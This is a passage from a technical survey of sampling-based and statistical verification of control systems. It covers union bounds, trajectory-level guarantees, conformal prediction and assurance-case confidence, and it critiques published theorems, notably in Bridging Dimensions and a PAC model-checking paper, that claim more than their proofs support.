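Bounds can also be uniform over time. If an engineer checks the test results as they arrive and stops as soon as the usual formula gives an ε below 1 percent, each check adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each sample size, that all hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − β, so the engineer may stop at any point. Wu and colleagues suggest using confidence sequences to fix proofs that use the same β at several stages without dividing it among them.

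Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, repeat tests while a simulated racing drone is flying. The drone uses a learned controller inside regions certified by sampling and a fallback planner elsewhere. One region, which they call global, comes from samples drawn before the flight. When the drone is outside it, the program tries to certify a further region:

1. Place a ball around the nearest point on the global region's edge.
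2. Simulate the learned controller from 158 random starts in the ball.
3. If any of them fails, shrink the ball to exclude the failure and draw 158 new starts.
4. Accept the ball when all 158 succeed.

The paper states with 99.9 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of starts in the accepted ball fail. Only the last batch counts as verification, and the paper leaves certifying the whole loop to future work.

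The union bound can close much of this gap. A ball in which more than 10 percent of starts fail passes one batch with probability at most 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6·10⁻⁸, so the chance of accepting any such ball over 10,000 batches is below 0.001. The bound holds over this many batches because the drone's program uses 158 samples per batch, while a fixed ball requires only 66 for β = 0.001.

The local and global regions each have their own ε and β, which refer to different sampling distributions. Smith and colleagues note that neither distribution describes the states the drone meets in flight. The two guarantees therefore cannot be added to give a single guarantee for the race. The global guarantee also requires its sampled bounds to hold at all time steps together, but the calculation gives ε = 0.1 only for each step separately.

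### Combining estimates while the system runs

A verified system is guaranteed safe only while the assumptions of the proof hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore monitor each assumption with a program that estimates how likely it is to hold, given the observations so far. They call this estimate "confidence", but unlike the confidence level 1 − β, it is a probability about the current run.

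One of their theorems states that if a combined monitor overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overestimates the probability of safety by at most e, because the assumptions imply safety. They tested five ways of combining two monitors on a car climbing a hill and on an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. In all ten cases, the largest measured overestimate was smaller for safety than for the assumptions.

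Underestimates of the probability of safety are harder to limit, since a system can be safe even when an assumption fails. To limit both overestimates and underestimates, the theorem sums the monitor's own average error, the chance that a run outside the model is safe anyway, and the chance that a run within the model is safe despite broken assumptions.

For the hill-climbing car, multiplying the two estimates overstated the chance of success by up to 0.18, while a weighted average overstated it by up to 0.47. A weighted average can be high even when one assumption almost certainly fails, and Ruchkin and colleagues could not prove a general limit on how much it overestimates.

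They do prove one for the product, but only if the assumptions are independent once the combined estimate is known. If two assumptions each hold half the time but never together, the product is 25 percent, although the probability that both hold is zero. Subtracting both failure probabilities from 1 gives the correct answer here, 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. If the separate estimates are correct, this method never overstates the joint probability, however the assumptions depend on each other.

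### Adding doubts in an assurance case

Engineers often present a verification result as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Other parts of the argument concern the accuracy of the plant model, the choice of sampling distribution and the correctness of the verifier's code. Some researchers assign a probability to each part and use these probabilities to calculate the confidence in the final claim.

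Rushby (2017) explains why a numerical measure of confidence would be useful. The aviation software standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, its most demanding level, and only 26 for Level D. Without such a measure, it is hard to judge how much assurance is lost by omitting the other 45.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals and knew of little evidence that any would give trustworthy results when safety engineers used it. Proponents usually presented an example with a plausible answer rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.

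Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply with a method that uses only elementary probability. It includes Fréchet bounds, which give the possible range for the probability of a combined claim when the dependence between its parts is unknown. For three premises at 99 percent each, the lower Fréchet bound is 97 percent, the same as the union bound. Bloomfield and Rushby show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples to other methods do not affect theirs. They still judge an argument mainly by its logic and how well it withstands challenge, and use the numbers to compare cost with confidence. Slides from NCC Group (2024) similarly describe the purpose of such calculations, including a "conservative sum of doubts", as exploring trade-offs rather than delivering a verdict.

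This reply answers the objection to the arithmetic, but Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that the results can be trusted. A sum of doubts is never too optimistic if experts list every doubt and underestimate none of them. Only experiments or historical studies can show how often experts fail to do this.

In a hybrid guarantee, the β of a sampled premise is an error rate over repeated data collections, while "95 percent sure that the plant model is accurate" is a person's degree of belief about one model. Adams's theorem applies to uncertainties that come from a single probability function, so it does not justify adding β = 0.01 to a 5 percent doubt about the model. An engineer also cannot convert β into a degree of belief without an estimate of how common bad systems are. The engineer can still add up the β values of the sampled premises and list the remaining assumptions in words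 beside the total.

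## From sampled states to whole trajectories

The 300 queries of e support a claim about uniformly drawn states. But in a running loop each state determines the next, and this may lead directly to the few states where the claim fails.

Suppose e(x) is 2 when |x| is at most 0.01 and 0 elsewhere. The bad states make up 1 percent of the interval, so, as before, 300 random queries miss all of them with probability about 0.049. Outside the bad region the loop halves x at every step, so even a start at 1 or −1 shrinks to 1/128, about 0.008, in seven steps. Every trajectory therefore enters the bad region within seven steps, and the next step moves x to about 2. The loop fails from every start, even though 99 percent of states stay in [−1, 1] at the next step. One simulated trajectory of eight steps would have revealed the failure, using at most eight evaluations of e instead of 300.

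Real controllers often create the same conditions, because they usually steer the system to a target, and trajectories then crowd into a small region around it. With more state variables, that region can be so small that random states almost never land in it. If six variables all halve at every step, after seven steps every trajectory is inside a cube that fills 128⁻⁶ of the original volume, about 2 parts in 10 trillion. The probability that even one of a billion random states lands in that cube is about 0.0002.

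Sampling states can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose the loop starts in [−0.5, 0.5] and e is faulty only between 0.6 and 0.9. Then 15 percent of the states in [−1, 1] are bad, but no trajectory reaches them.

### Adding risk over time

An engineer might multiply the 1 percent by eight steps and report a risk of at most 8 percent, when the true figure is 100 percent. The union bound does allow adding over time, but each term has to be the probability of a bad state at that particular step. Writing B for the set of bad states,

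P(x(t) is in B for some t < T) ≤ P(x(0) in B) + P(x(1) in B) + … + P(x(T−1) in B).

For uniformly drawn starts, the terms in the counterexample are as follows:

| Step t | States still inside [−1, 1] lie within | Share of starts that reach the bad region at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 1% |
| 1 | ±0.5 | 1% |
| 2 | ±0.25 | 2% |
| 3 | ±0.125 | 4% |
| 4 | ±0.063 | 8% |
| 5 | ±0.031 | 16% |
| 6 | ±0.016 | 32% |
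| 7 | ±0.008 | 36% |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so the bound is exact here. The engineer's mistake was to use the first row eight times.

Using one ε for every step is valid if the loop leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. For example, rotating a disc about its center keeps uniformly sampled points uniformly distributed. A bad region with 1 percent of the area then contains 1 percent of trajectories at each step, so at most 8 percent reach it over eight steps.

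Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2023) explain in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* that samples of a first transition, from x(0) to x(1), support no conclusion about the second without further assumptions, because x(1) has a different distribution from x(0). In their example, the state space is a grid of cells. All trajectories from one cell pass through the same part of a second cell, and every state in that part moves to an unsafe cell next. Transitions sampled uniformly from the whole second cell suggest that a trajectory from the first cell may well end up safe, although none does.

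### One run as one sample

An engineer can avoid the sum by treating each complete run as a single sample. The engineer draws a starting state, runs the loop for T steps and records whether it stayed safe throughout. If 300 such runs are all safe, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 1 percent of starting states lead to a violation within T steps. States within a run depend on each other, but runs from independently drawn starting states are independent, so 300 runs count as 300 samples however long they are.

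In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) computed risks both for single times and for whole runs. They simulated a quadrotor for five seconds and enclosed its states at each quarter-second in an ellipsoid. With 1,500 test runs and β = 10⁻⁹, the bound on the probability of being outside the ellipsoid at a single time ranged from 0.053 to 0.085. Over 20 steps these bounds add up to more than 1, so the sum gives no guarantee. Counting the runs that were outside an ellipsoid at any time gave a bound of 0.091. The sum is much larger because a run that is outside at one time is often outside at others too, and the sum counts it again each time.

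Krasowski and colleagues then used the tube to check a flight requirement that included limits on height and speed. Testing that requirement directly on the runs gave a smaller ε, 0.022. But if the requirement changes, a sound calculation can check the new one against the tube without new runs, at the same ε and β.

Conformal prediction benefits in the same way. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) train a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its initial state. They compute a sound over-approximation of the network's predictions for all initial states, then widen it by a calibrated bound on the prediction error. An earlier version of this approach calibrated each state variable at each time step separately. A quadcopter with 12 variables and 100 steps would then have 1,200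 errors to bound, and 99.99 percent coverage of the whole trajectory would have required at least 24 million calibration runs. Hashemi and colleagues instead gave each run a single score, its largest scaled error, and used 20,000 runs.

A guarantee from sampling whole runs holds only under the conditions of the test, including its horizon. If we shrink the bad region in the counterexample to |x| ≤ 0.00001, only 0.13 percent of starts fail within eight steps. There is then a 68 percent chance that 300 runs of that length will all be safe, even though every trajectory leaves the safe set by step 18.

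A longer horizon requires many more runs if the engineer wants to know where the missed trajectories go. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove that for some systems, any method based on independent runs needs a number of runs that grows roughly like (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ to match the true reachable set to within a distance r, where n is the number of state variables. Here e^(LT) is again the largest factor by which trajectories can spread apart in time T under a Lipschitz constant L. With L = 1, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of runs by about 7 for two variables and about 400 for six. The ε guarantee avoids this growth because it allows a share ε of trajectories to end up anywhere.

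*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) notes that the distribution also has to stay fixed for the holdout method, the scenario approach and conformal prediction. For trajectories, this distribution covers the initial states and any random disturbances. The controller has to stay the same too, since a different controller produces different trajectories from the same initial states.

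### Repeating a one-step guarantee

Wu and colleagues' one-step guarantee is that most states in the safe set are likely to stay in it at the next step. They propose applying this guarantee again at every step while the system operates, to cover long periods without sampling long runs.

Their reason is that the uniform distribution over states only measures the volume of the safe set. Whether a state is likely to stay safe depends on where it lies, not on how often the system visits it, so they consider the measure valid no matter how the distribution of states changes over time. They conclude that whenever the system is in the safe set, its current state is very probably one that is likely to stay safe, with the probability "measured by the reference volume". They add that this does not guarantee safety for every possible trajectory, and they consider such a guarantee infeasible for systems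 with unknown dynamics and disturbances.

The argument is correct that if 99 percent of the volume is good today, 99 percent will be good at every later step. But its conclusion about the current state requires that state to be uniformly distributed over the set. After seven steps of the original counterexample, every trajectory still inside [−1, 1] is in the bad region, so the probability that its state is good is zero. The caveat about "every possible trajectory" suggests that a few trajectories might fail, but all of them can fail even when the one-step guarantee is true.

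The certification procedure would not prevent this. The one-to-one version, which tests one disturbance per sampled state, accepts whenever no sampled next state leaves the safe set, because a certificate that equals zero throughout the set then meets all the sampled conditions. This version needs 15,053 samples for a joint violation probability of 0.0025. In the loop with the narrower bad region, there is an 86 percent chance that all of those samples miss the region. The resulting certificate is true, since 99.999 percent of states stay in the set at the next step, but every trajectory leaves by step 18.

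Wu and colleagues' theorems hold for any distribution of states as long as the samples come from it, so an engineer could repair the guarantee by running the loop to step t many times, certifying the next step under the distribution of the states reached, and repeating this for each t. The joint violation probabilities can then be added, so 20 steps at 0.0025 each have a total risk of at most 5 percent, and the β values add too. But this already requires running the loop from the start, and testing the complete runs gives a single ε without summing over steps.

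### Building longer behaviors from short pieces

Coppola and colleagues try to go beyond the sampled horizon by building an abstraction, a finite graph that imitates the system:

1. Divide the state space into labeled regions and record the sequence of labels along each sampled run.
2. Cut the sequences into overlapping pieces of a fixed length, and make each observed piece a node of the graph.
3. Connect two pieces, like dominoes, if the end of one matches the beginning of the other.
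4. Check the safety property on every path through the graph.

The last step is sound, and it covers paths that no single sampled run followed from start to finish. Its conclusion still depends on the samples, because the system may produce a piece that none of them contains. The scenario approach bounds the probability that a new run of the sampled length contains such a piece.

The bound does not necessarily hold for longer runs, as Coppola and colleagues show with a loop much like the counterexample. The loop halves x while x is above a small threshold λ. Otherwise, it sets x to 0.5·x + 0.5, a jump back into the upper half of [0, 1]. Only a fraction λ of random starting points jump at the first step, but every trajectory jumps eventually.

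For λ = 0.01, seven steps are enough to reach every region that a trajectory ever visits. Coppola and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 runs of nine states each and obtained a guarantee with no time limit. With β = 10⁻¹², at most 0.35 percent of starts ever produce an unobserved pair of labels. They found the seven-step figure by analyzing the loop's formula, which an engineer with only a simulator may not have.

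Sampled runs that are too short to show every piece can still give a bound for all time if the engineer knows that, of all the initial states that will ever produce a given set of pieces, at least a share φ do so within the sampled horizon. A bound of ε for that horizon then becomes ε/φ for all time. Coppola and colleagues derive φ for stable linear systems from limits on how quickly the system contracts.

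In the paper's example, 10,000 runs of four states give φ = 0.000457. The paper reports ε = 7.45·10⁻⁹, which gives a bound of about 0.000016 for all time. That ε cannot be right, because 10,000 runs at β = 10⁻¹² can't support a value below about 0.0028, even in the most favorable case. Dividing 0.0028 by φ gives about 6, which is above 1, so no guarantee remains. Longer runs would help. By the paper's calculation, every trajectory of this system settles into the region around its resting point within nine steps, so runs of 11 states would make φ equal to 1.

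### When the distribution changes

Hashemi and colleagues address the gap between a simulator and the real system. They assume that the distributions of simulated and real trajectories differ by at most τ, for example in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. A tube that contains 95 percent of simulated trajectories then contains at least 95 percent minus τ of real ones.

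They tested this by adding more noise to simulated systems and treating the noisier versions as the real ones. The last two columns show how often the calibrated error bound held on the noisier system, with and without an allowance for τ:

| System | Measured shift | Guaranteed coverage | With allowance | Without allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.14 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, more noise | 0.24 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
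| Van der Pol oscillator, run in reverse | 0.21 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

In both quadcopter tests, even the tube without the allowance contained all 10,000 test trajectories, because the sound over-approximation was loose enough to hide the statistical error. The oscillator's tube had less slack and contained only 56.5 percent of its test trajectories.

The user has to supply τ. Hashemi and colleagues checked their value by comparing 300,000 trajectories from each version of the system, but a team with that many real trajectories could calibrate on them directly. The method also cannot give a 99 percent guarantee unless τ is below 0.01, so it suits small shifts or lower target probabilities.

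A team can also cause the shift by using the calibration result to redesign the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which such a redesign makes a safe system unsafe from almost every starting state. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, the control input, but the true rate is −(1 + x)·u. The team first runs the system with u fixed at −0.3. x actually rises, so every run is safe, and over two units of time the model's error stays below 1.34 in 90 percent of runs.

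The team then builds a new controller that allows for an error of 1.34. The safety rule now requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5·x. The model predicts that this will push x up, but it actually pushes x down, and the trajectories leave the safe set. Because the error is (2 + x)·|u|, the stronger control also raises it above 2.5 from every start, so the original bound, which was correct for the old controller, never holds for the new one.

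To address this, they update the controller in stages. After each stage, they collect new runs, calculate a new error bound and add an allowance for how much the next controller update could increase the error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) applies the same approach to planning in environments that react to the controller. For each new controller, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain a guarantee that covers most starting states with a stated confidence.

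The allowance depends on Lipschitz constants for the true system, the model and the controller, and the resulting bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Over a long horizon, the team can therefore make only very small changes at each stage unless it estimates the system's sensitivity from data. That estimate is another sampled premise, and its chance of error adds to β.

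## A worked case: verifying an image-based controller through a simpler one

A controller that steers by camera images takes in thousands of pixel values, and engineers rarely have a formula for the image a camera will produce in a given state. Reachability tools therefore cannot analyze the control loop directly. In *Bridging Dimensions* (2023, presented at Formal Methods 2024), Geng, Baldauf and colleagues proposed verifying a small controller that imitates the image-based one, measuring how far apart the two drive the system, and widening the small controller's reachable tube by that distance.

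### The steps, sound and sampled

One of their three test problems is a pendulum. It starts with an angle between 0 and 2 and an angular velocity between −2 and 0, and after 30 steps its angle must lie between 0 and 0.35. The image-based controller receives a 64-by-64 image and the angular velocity, and has ten convolutional layers. The method works as follows:

1. Train one or more small networks to imitate the image-based controller. Each has two layers of 20 neurons and receives the exact state instead of an image. The training also lowers the network's Lipschitz constant, because smoother networks give tighter tubes.
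2. Compute an over-approximation of each small controller's reachable tube with POLAR, a reachability tool.
3. Divide the initial set into regions. From random starts in each region, run the system once with each controller and record the largest distance between the two runs at any time step. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a bound, b.
4. Widen the tube by b in every direction.
5. Return "safe" if the widened set at the final step lies inside the goal.

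If step 5 fails although simulations succeed, the method retrains the small controllers or splits the regions and tries again.

| Step | Type of reasoning | Could bad samples cause a false "safe"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitate | sampled, search-only | no, a poor imitation only increases the distances in step 3 |
| 2. Compute the tube | sound | no, it uses no samples |
| 3. Bound the distance | sampled, premise | yes |
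| 4. Widen the tube | sound if b is a true bound | only through b |
| 5. Check the goal | sound if the widened tube is correct | only through b |

The method also assumes that the camera always produces the same image for the same state. When Geng and colleagues added noise to the state before generating the image, the method verified fewer starting states.

### From one random start to every start

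The problem that Geng and colleagues set themselves is a worst-case claim, that the image-based controller reaches the goal from every start in the initial set. Their Theorem 1 is weaker because it includes a probability. Write R for the image-based controller's whole reachable tube and R̂ for the widened tube. The theorem states that

Pr(R ⊆ R̂) ≥ 1 − α.

R contains the runs from all starts and does not depend on the calibration data, so b is the only random quantity. The theorem therefore gives a uniform guarantee that, with confidence 1 − α, the widened tube contains every run.

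The proof in the appendix first uses conformal prediction to show that, for one new start drawn at random like the calibration starts, the distance between the two runs is at most b with probability at least 1 − α. Geng and colleagues then write that "if any trajectory differences starting from this initial set satisfy the specified confidence", then "the reachable set containing all trajectories will satisfy this confidence, too". This inference is invalid because a bound that holds with a given probability for one random trajectory need not hold with that probability for all trajectories at once. The paper does not contain this objection or the calculations below, which come from comparing its theorems with its proofs and experiments.

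Suppose the two controllers drive the pendulum identically from almost every start in a region, but glare makes the image-based controller miss the goal from a thousandth of the starts. The experiments use 60 calibration runs per region and α = 0.05, so b is the third-largest distance. It is zero unless at least three of the 60 starts are bad, which happens with probability about 0.00003. The method therefore almost always adds nothing to the tube and can label the whole region safe. According to the theorem, the widened tube contains every run with probability at least 95 percent, but the actual probability in this case is about 0.003 percent. The statement about one random start still holds, since 99.9 percent of starts are safe.

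The calibration data usually shows that b does not bound the distance for every start. Geng and colleagues chose 60 runs partly so that b would not be the largest observed distance. If the three largest distances differ, two of the 60 runs have distances greater than b. The widened tube may still contain those runs, because POLAR's tube is usually larger than the true one, but the proof does not establish this.

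The proof does support the following argument about a fresh random start:

1. The small controller's run from that start lies in its tube, because POLAR is sound.
2. With probability at least 95 percent, the image-based controller's run stays within b of the small controller's run at every step.
3. The image-based controller's run then lies in the widened tube throughout.

The 95 percent probability is an average over calibration data and starting states. It applies to the whole run because each calibration run contributes only its largest distance. One formula in the appendix puts "for all times" outside the probability, which would make the guarantee apply only to each time separately, but the paper's definition of b supports the stronger guarantee for the whole run.

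A second version of the method bounds the difference between the two controllers' commands and widens the small controller's range of commands by this bound at every step. The paper's definition compares commands along two separate runs, while its pseudocode compares them at the states of the image-based controller's run. Either comparison supports a guarantee for one random start, because the widened tube contains both runs as long as the bound holds. Comparing commands only at states the small controller visits would not be enough, since the image-based controller soon reaches other states. Theorem 2 uses the same invalid step to extend this result to the whole tube.

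### Joining 64 regions

For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues divide the initial set into 64 equal squares and calibrate each at α = 0.05. Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, every initial state the method labels safe is safe. To keep the same α for all regions together, the proof relies on the premise that "the verification regions are independent".

Even if 64 statements are independent and each is true with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. The proof of Theorem 4, which joins the regions' tubes, has a related mistake. It takes the union of the 64 events, which gives the probability that at least one tube contains what it should, but the theorem requires all 64 tubes to do so.

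The union bound would give a joint level of 95 percent if each region had α = 0.05/64. Conformal prediction then needs at least 1,279 calibration runs per region to return a finite bound, and with exactly that many the bound is the largest observed distance. If the regions' data and fresh starts are independent, 1,248 runs are enough. The other two test problems have more regions:

| Problem | Regions | All regions correct, if independent at 95% each | Runs per region for a joint 95% by the union bound |
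|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 64 | 4% | 1,279 |
| Mountain car | 72 | 2.5% | 1,439 |
| Cart-pole | 625 | about 1 in 80 trillion | 12,499 |

The paper reports 60 runs per region for all three problems. For the cart-pole's 625 regions, that would be 37,500 runs, but the paper gives a total of 76,800. Even the larger total is far below the 7.8 million required in the last row.

Even with these larger samples, the guarantee would cover only one random start in each region. For the pendulum, the corrected guarantee would apply to 64 runs, one from a random state in each square, all staying in their tubes.

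A single start drawn uniformly from the whole initial set needs no correction. It falls in each square with probability 1/64, and only that square's bound matters for the run. Its chance of leaving the widened tube is therefore at most

(1/64)·0.05 + (1/64)·0.05 + … + (1/64)·0.05 = 0.05,

with one term for each square. The weights always add up to 1, so the result also holds if some squares are more common than others in operation, as long as starts are uniform within each square. Calibrating by region thus makes the guarantee less dependent on the sampling distribution than a single calibration over the whole set would.

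### Retraining and splitting regions

The published procedure repeats the calibration while it searches for good controllers. If b exceeds a chosen limit in some region, the procedure requires closer imitation and splits the region. If b is small enough but the tube misses the goal, it requires a smoother network. It measures the distances again after each change and returns the latest controllers and their bounds when computing time runs out.

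According to the pseudocode, each calibration draws fresh starts, but repeating the procedure until a controller passes can still select a bound that is too small by chance. Suppose a small controller strays beyond the limit from 10 percent of the starts in its region. The third-largest of 60 distances falls below the limit with a probability of about 5 percent, so three or four of 64 such regions would pass at the first attempt. If the procedure produced up to 20 equally poor controllers for one region and stopped at the first success, it would have a 66 percent chance of accepting one. The accepted bound would fail for at least 10 percent of starts, twice the nominal rate.

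The calibration can remain valid after a region is split if every new region gets fresh runs, but a joint guarantee then requires more runs per region. Cutting each of the pendulum's 64 squares into four would raise the requirement for a joint 95 percent guarantee from 1,279 runs per region to 5,119.

The holdout method would remove this effect by calibrating the final controllers and regions once more on new runs. For the pendulum, this would take another 3,840 runs at the paper's sample size. Geng and colleagues do not say whether the 60 runs per region in their experiments came after the last retraining.

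### What the experiments measured

For the tests, Geng and colleagues divided the initial sets into much smaller cells. The pendulum has 40,000 cells, with 625 in each calibration region. They simulated the image-based controller from ten random starts in each cell and called the cell truly safe if all ten runs reached the goal. For each method, the table gives the share of truly safe cells that the method verified and its precision, which is the share of verified cells that were truly safe. The first column is a baseline that applies conformal prediction directly to the image-based controller.

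| Problem | Conformal prediction alone | Distance bound, one small controller | Distance bound, several | Command bound, one small controller | Command bound, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6%; 0.9998 | 46.6%; 0.9880 | 79.4%; 0.9985 | 6.0%; 1.0000 | 40.5%; 0.9997 |
| Mountain car | 46.9%; 0.9916 | 72.2%; 0.9621 | 72.1%; 0.9793 | 10.5%; 0.9999 | 26.6%; 1.0000 |
| Cart-pole | 67.0%; 1.0000 | 72.3%; 0.9999 | 74.5%; 1.0000 | 65.5%; 1.0000 | 72.4%; 1.0000 |

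With several small controllers, the distance version verified more safe cells than the baseline on all three problems. The command version verified fewer on the pendulum and the mountain car. Precision for the hybrid methods ranged from 0.962 to 1.000. The precision of 0.9999 for the mountain car with a single command bound is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 0.36 percent of unsafe cells passed. Given the ratio of safe to unsafe cells, that would make the precision about 0.96.

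Geng and colleagues write that α = 0.05 "sets the minimum precision to 0.95". This does not follow from the guarantee for one random start, which limits to 5 percent the chance that the start is in a verified cell and also fails. By the paper's figures, about 36 percent of the pendulum's cells are truly safe, and the best method verified cells covering about 29 percent of the initial set. If failures reached the 5 percent limit, about 18 percent of the verified starts would fail, so the guaranteed precision is about 82 percent. The single command bound verified only about 2 percent of the set, so every start it verified could fail and the guarantee would still hold.

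Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 95 percent, none of the verified starts fails. This is a stronger guarantee than a precision of 95 percent. Yet seven of the twelve hybrid results have a precision below 1, so simulations found a failing start inside a cell the method had labeled safe. The distance bound with one small controller made such mistakes on all three problems. If the theorem were true and the three data sets were independent, the probability of this would be at most 1 in 8,000. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the theorem as worded.

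They are much better evidence for a claim about random starts. For the pendulum with several distance bounds, about 17 of some 11,400 verified cells contained a failing run, so at most 0.15 percent of the simulated starts in those cells failed, far fewer than the guarantee allows.

However, the standard of comparison is itself based on samples. If 5 percent of the starting states in a cell fail, there is still a 60 percent chance that all ten runs succeed and the cell is counted as truly safe.

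### Limitations and later work

Geng and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that sampling from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". The warning is fair, because the method does not solve the original worst-case problem. The proof supports only a claim about one random start, but a reader could take the downgrade to mean that the claim about every start holds with 95 percent confidence, as Theorems 1 and 3 state.

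They also suggest replacing the sampled bound with an exhaustive comparison of the two networks by satisfiability solving. In a later poster, Ruchkin (2024), one of the paper's authors, lists this comparison, "without statistical bounds", as future work. If it succeeded and the solver had a valid description of the images the camera can produce, step 3 would become sound and the method could prove the original claim.

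The theorems have the same wording in the 2024 conference version. The group's web page about the talk, University of Florida's *Yuang presents high dimensional reachability at FM*, links to the paper, code, posters and slides but lists no correction. But the group's later papers state their guarantees more carefully.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, study a car in which a neural network estimates position from an image and a separate controller acts on the estimate. They divide the state space into M regions and use conformal prediction to bound the estimation error in each, since blurred images may cause larger errors in some regions than in others. A sound tool then computes the reachable tube under these error bounds.

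A run can pass through several regions, and a failed bound in any of them can invalidate the tube. Waite and colleagues therefore give each of the M regions a failure probability of α/M, so that the union bound limits the failure probability for the whole run to α. Their theorem states that one random run stays inside the tube at all times with probability at least 1 − α. The proof applies to a single run and does not extend the result to all runs. If the run leaves the tube, the estimation error must have exceeded its bound at that step or earlier, which happens with probability at most α.

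Waite and colleagues also keep the search separate from the calibration, using 500 runs to choose the regions and another 1,500 to compute the bounds. On the mountain car, seven regions reduced the maximum width of the reachable set to 0.115, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds vary with time, but the computation took about five times as long. They cite *Bridging Dimensions* as an earlier hybrid method but do not mention the problem with its theorems.

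*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends this method by letting the regions have different failure probabilities that add up to α. In its mountain-car tests, the error bounds held throughout 94.7 to 96.1 percent of 2,000 new runs, close to the 95 percent target. The other 78 to 106 runs broke a bound, which the guarantee allows because it applies to a single random run. The theorem's wording leaves a small gap, because its probability refers only to the start and the perception noise, with the error bounds already fixed, while conformal prediction also averages over calibration data. With 1,500 calibration runs, the true coverage should usually lie within about a percentage point of the average.

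In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) return to verdicts about every starting state. They train a network to generate the camera image from the state, substitute it for the camera in the control loop, and compute sound reachable tubes for the resulting system. They use 1,000 simulated runs to decide which cells to check first and how to split some of them. These samples are search-only, because every verdict still comes from a sound tube. On a cart-pole problem with four state variables, they split cells according to how strongly each variable affects the controller's commands, which reduced the undecided share of the initial set from 21.9 to 8.2 percent.

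A "safe" verdict from this method covers every starting state in a cell and involves no probability, but it applies only to the loop with generated images. The paper compares that loop with the real one from 20 starting states per problem. The average difference was at most 0.8 percent of the state range on three problems and 4.45 percent on a braking car. Extending the verdict to the real camera would require a bound on this difference for every starting state, which an average over 20 runs does not provide.

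## Published guarantees that claimed more than their proofs gave

*Bridging Dimensions* is not the only example. In the paper that introduced their one-step guarantee, Wu and colleagues question three earlier arguments about systems with unknown equations. They write that an error invalidates one of the guarantees. For the other two, they say only that a step needs more justification, so those conclusions may still be true.

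### Random times that served twice

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, learn a formula for a system that they can run but whose equations they do not know. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes a guarantee with both a confidence level and a permitted failure rate. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw N random starts and M random times, and record each run's state at all M times.
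2. Fit a formula, such as a polynomial in time, that makes the largest error at the recorded points, ξ, as small as possible.
3. If the formula's predictions stay more than ξ away from the unsafe states, conclude that the real system spends little time in them.

The scenario approach counts each random time as one sample. For runs chosen in advance, it supports the conclusion that, with confidence 1 − β₁, each run stays within ξ of the formula for all but a fraction ε₁ of the time. Wu and colleagues do not dispute this.

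Theorem 4 extends the result to starts that nobody ran. Call a start good if its run stays within ξ of the formula for at least a share 1 − ε₁ of the time. The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − β₂, at least a share 1 − ε₂ of all starts are good, each with confidence 1 − β₁. The proof goes as follows:

1. Hold the M times fixed and treat the starts as the samples. With confidence 1 − β₂, at least a share 1 − ε₂ of all starts would match the formula to within ξ at all M times.
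2. Take any start that matches. Adding its run to the data would not change the formula, so the result for runs chosen in advance applies to it.

The last step is invalid because the result for runs chosen in advance requires a start that does not depend on the random times, and this start qualified only because it matched at those times. Wu and colleagues conclude that using the same times in both steps "invalidates the PAC guarantee".

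Suppose every run follows a simple formula except during the same tenth of the time, when it jumps away. With M = 20 sampled times, the chance that none falls in that tenth is 12 percent (0.9²⁰). If none does, every start matches the formula perfectly, however many the team draws. More starts make β₂ smaller but leave the 12 percent unchanged, so the risk of unlucky sampled times must lower confidence in the whole conclusion. Theorem 4 instead attaches β₁ to the individual starts, where its meaning is unclear, because once the data are fixed each start is either good or not.

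Bai Xue and Arvind Easwaran co-wrote both papers, so this is partly a correction by the original researchers. In the new paper's own theorem, each sampled state is tested against a separate batch of gusts. This avoids the problem because a state and its batch together count as one sample.

The same design works for times. If every start has its own M random times, a single use of the scenario approach puts a limit α on the probability that a fresh start would miss the formula at one or more of M fresh times. The fresh times appear only in the proof, so nobody has to draw them, and they are independent of the fitted formula. A start that strays from the formula for more than a share s of the time would miss it at one or more of these times with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)ᴹ. By Markov's inequality, the share of such starts is therefore at most

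α/(1 − (1 − s)ᴹ).

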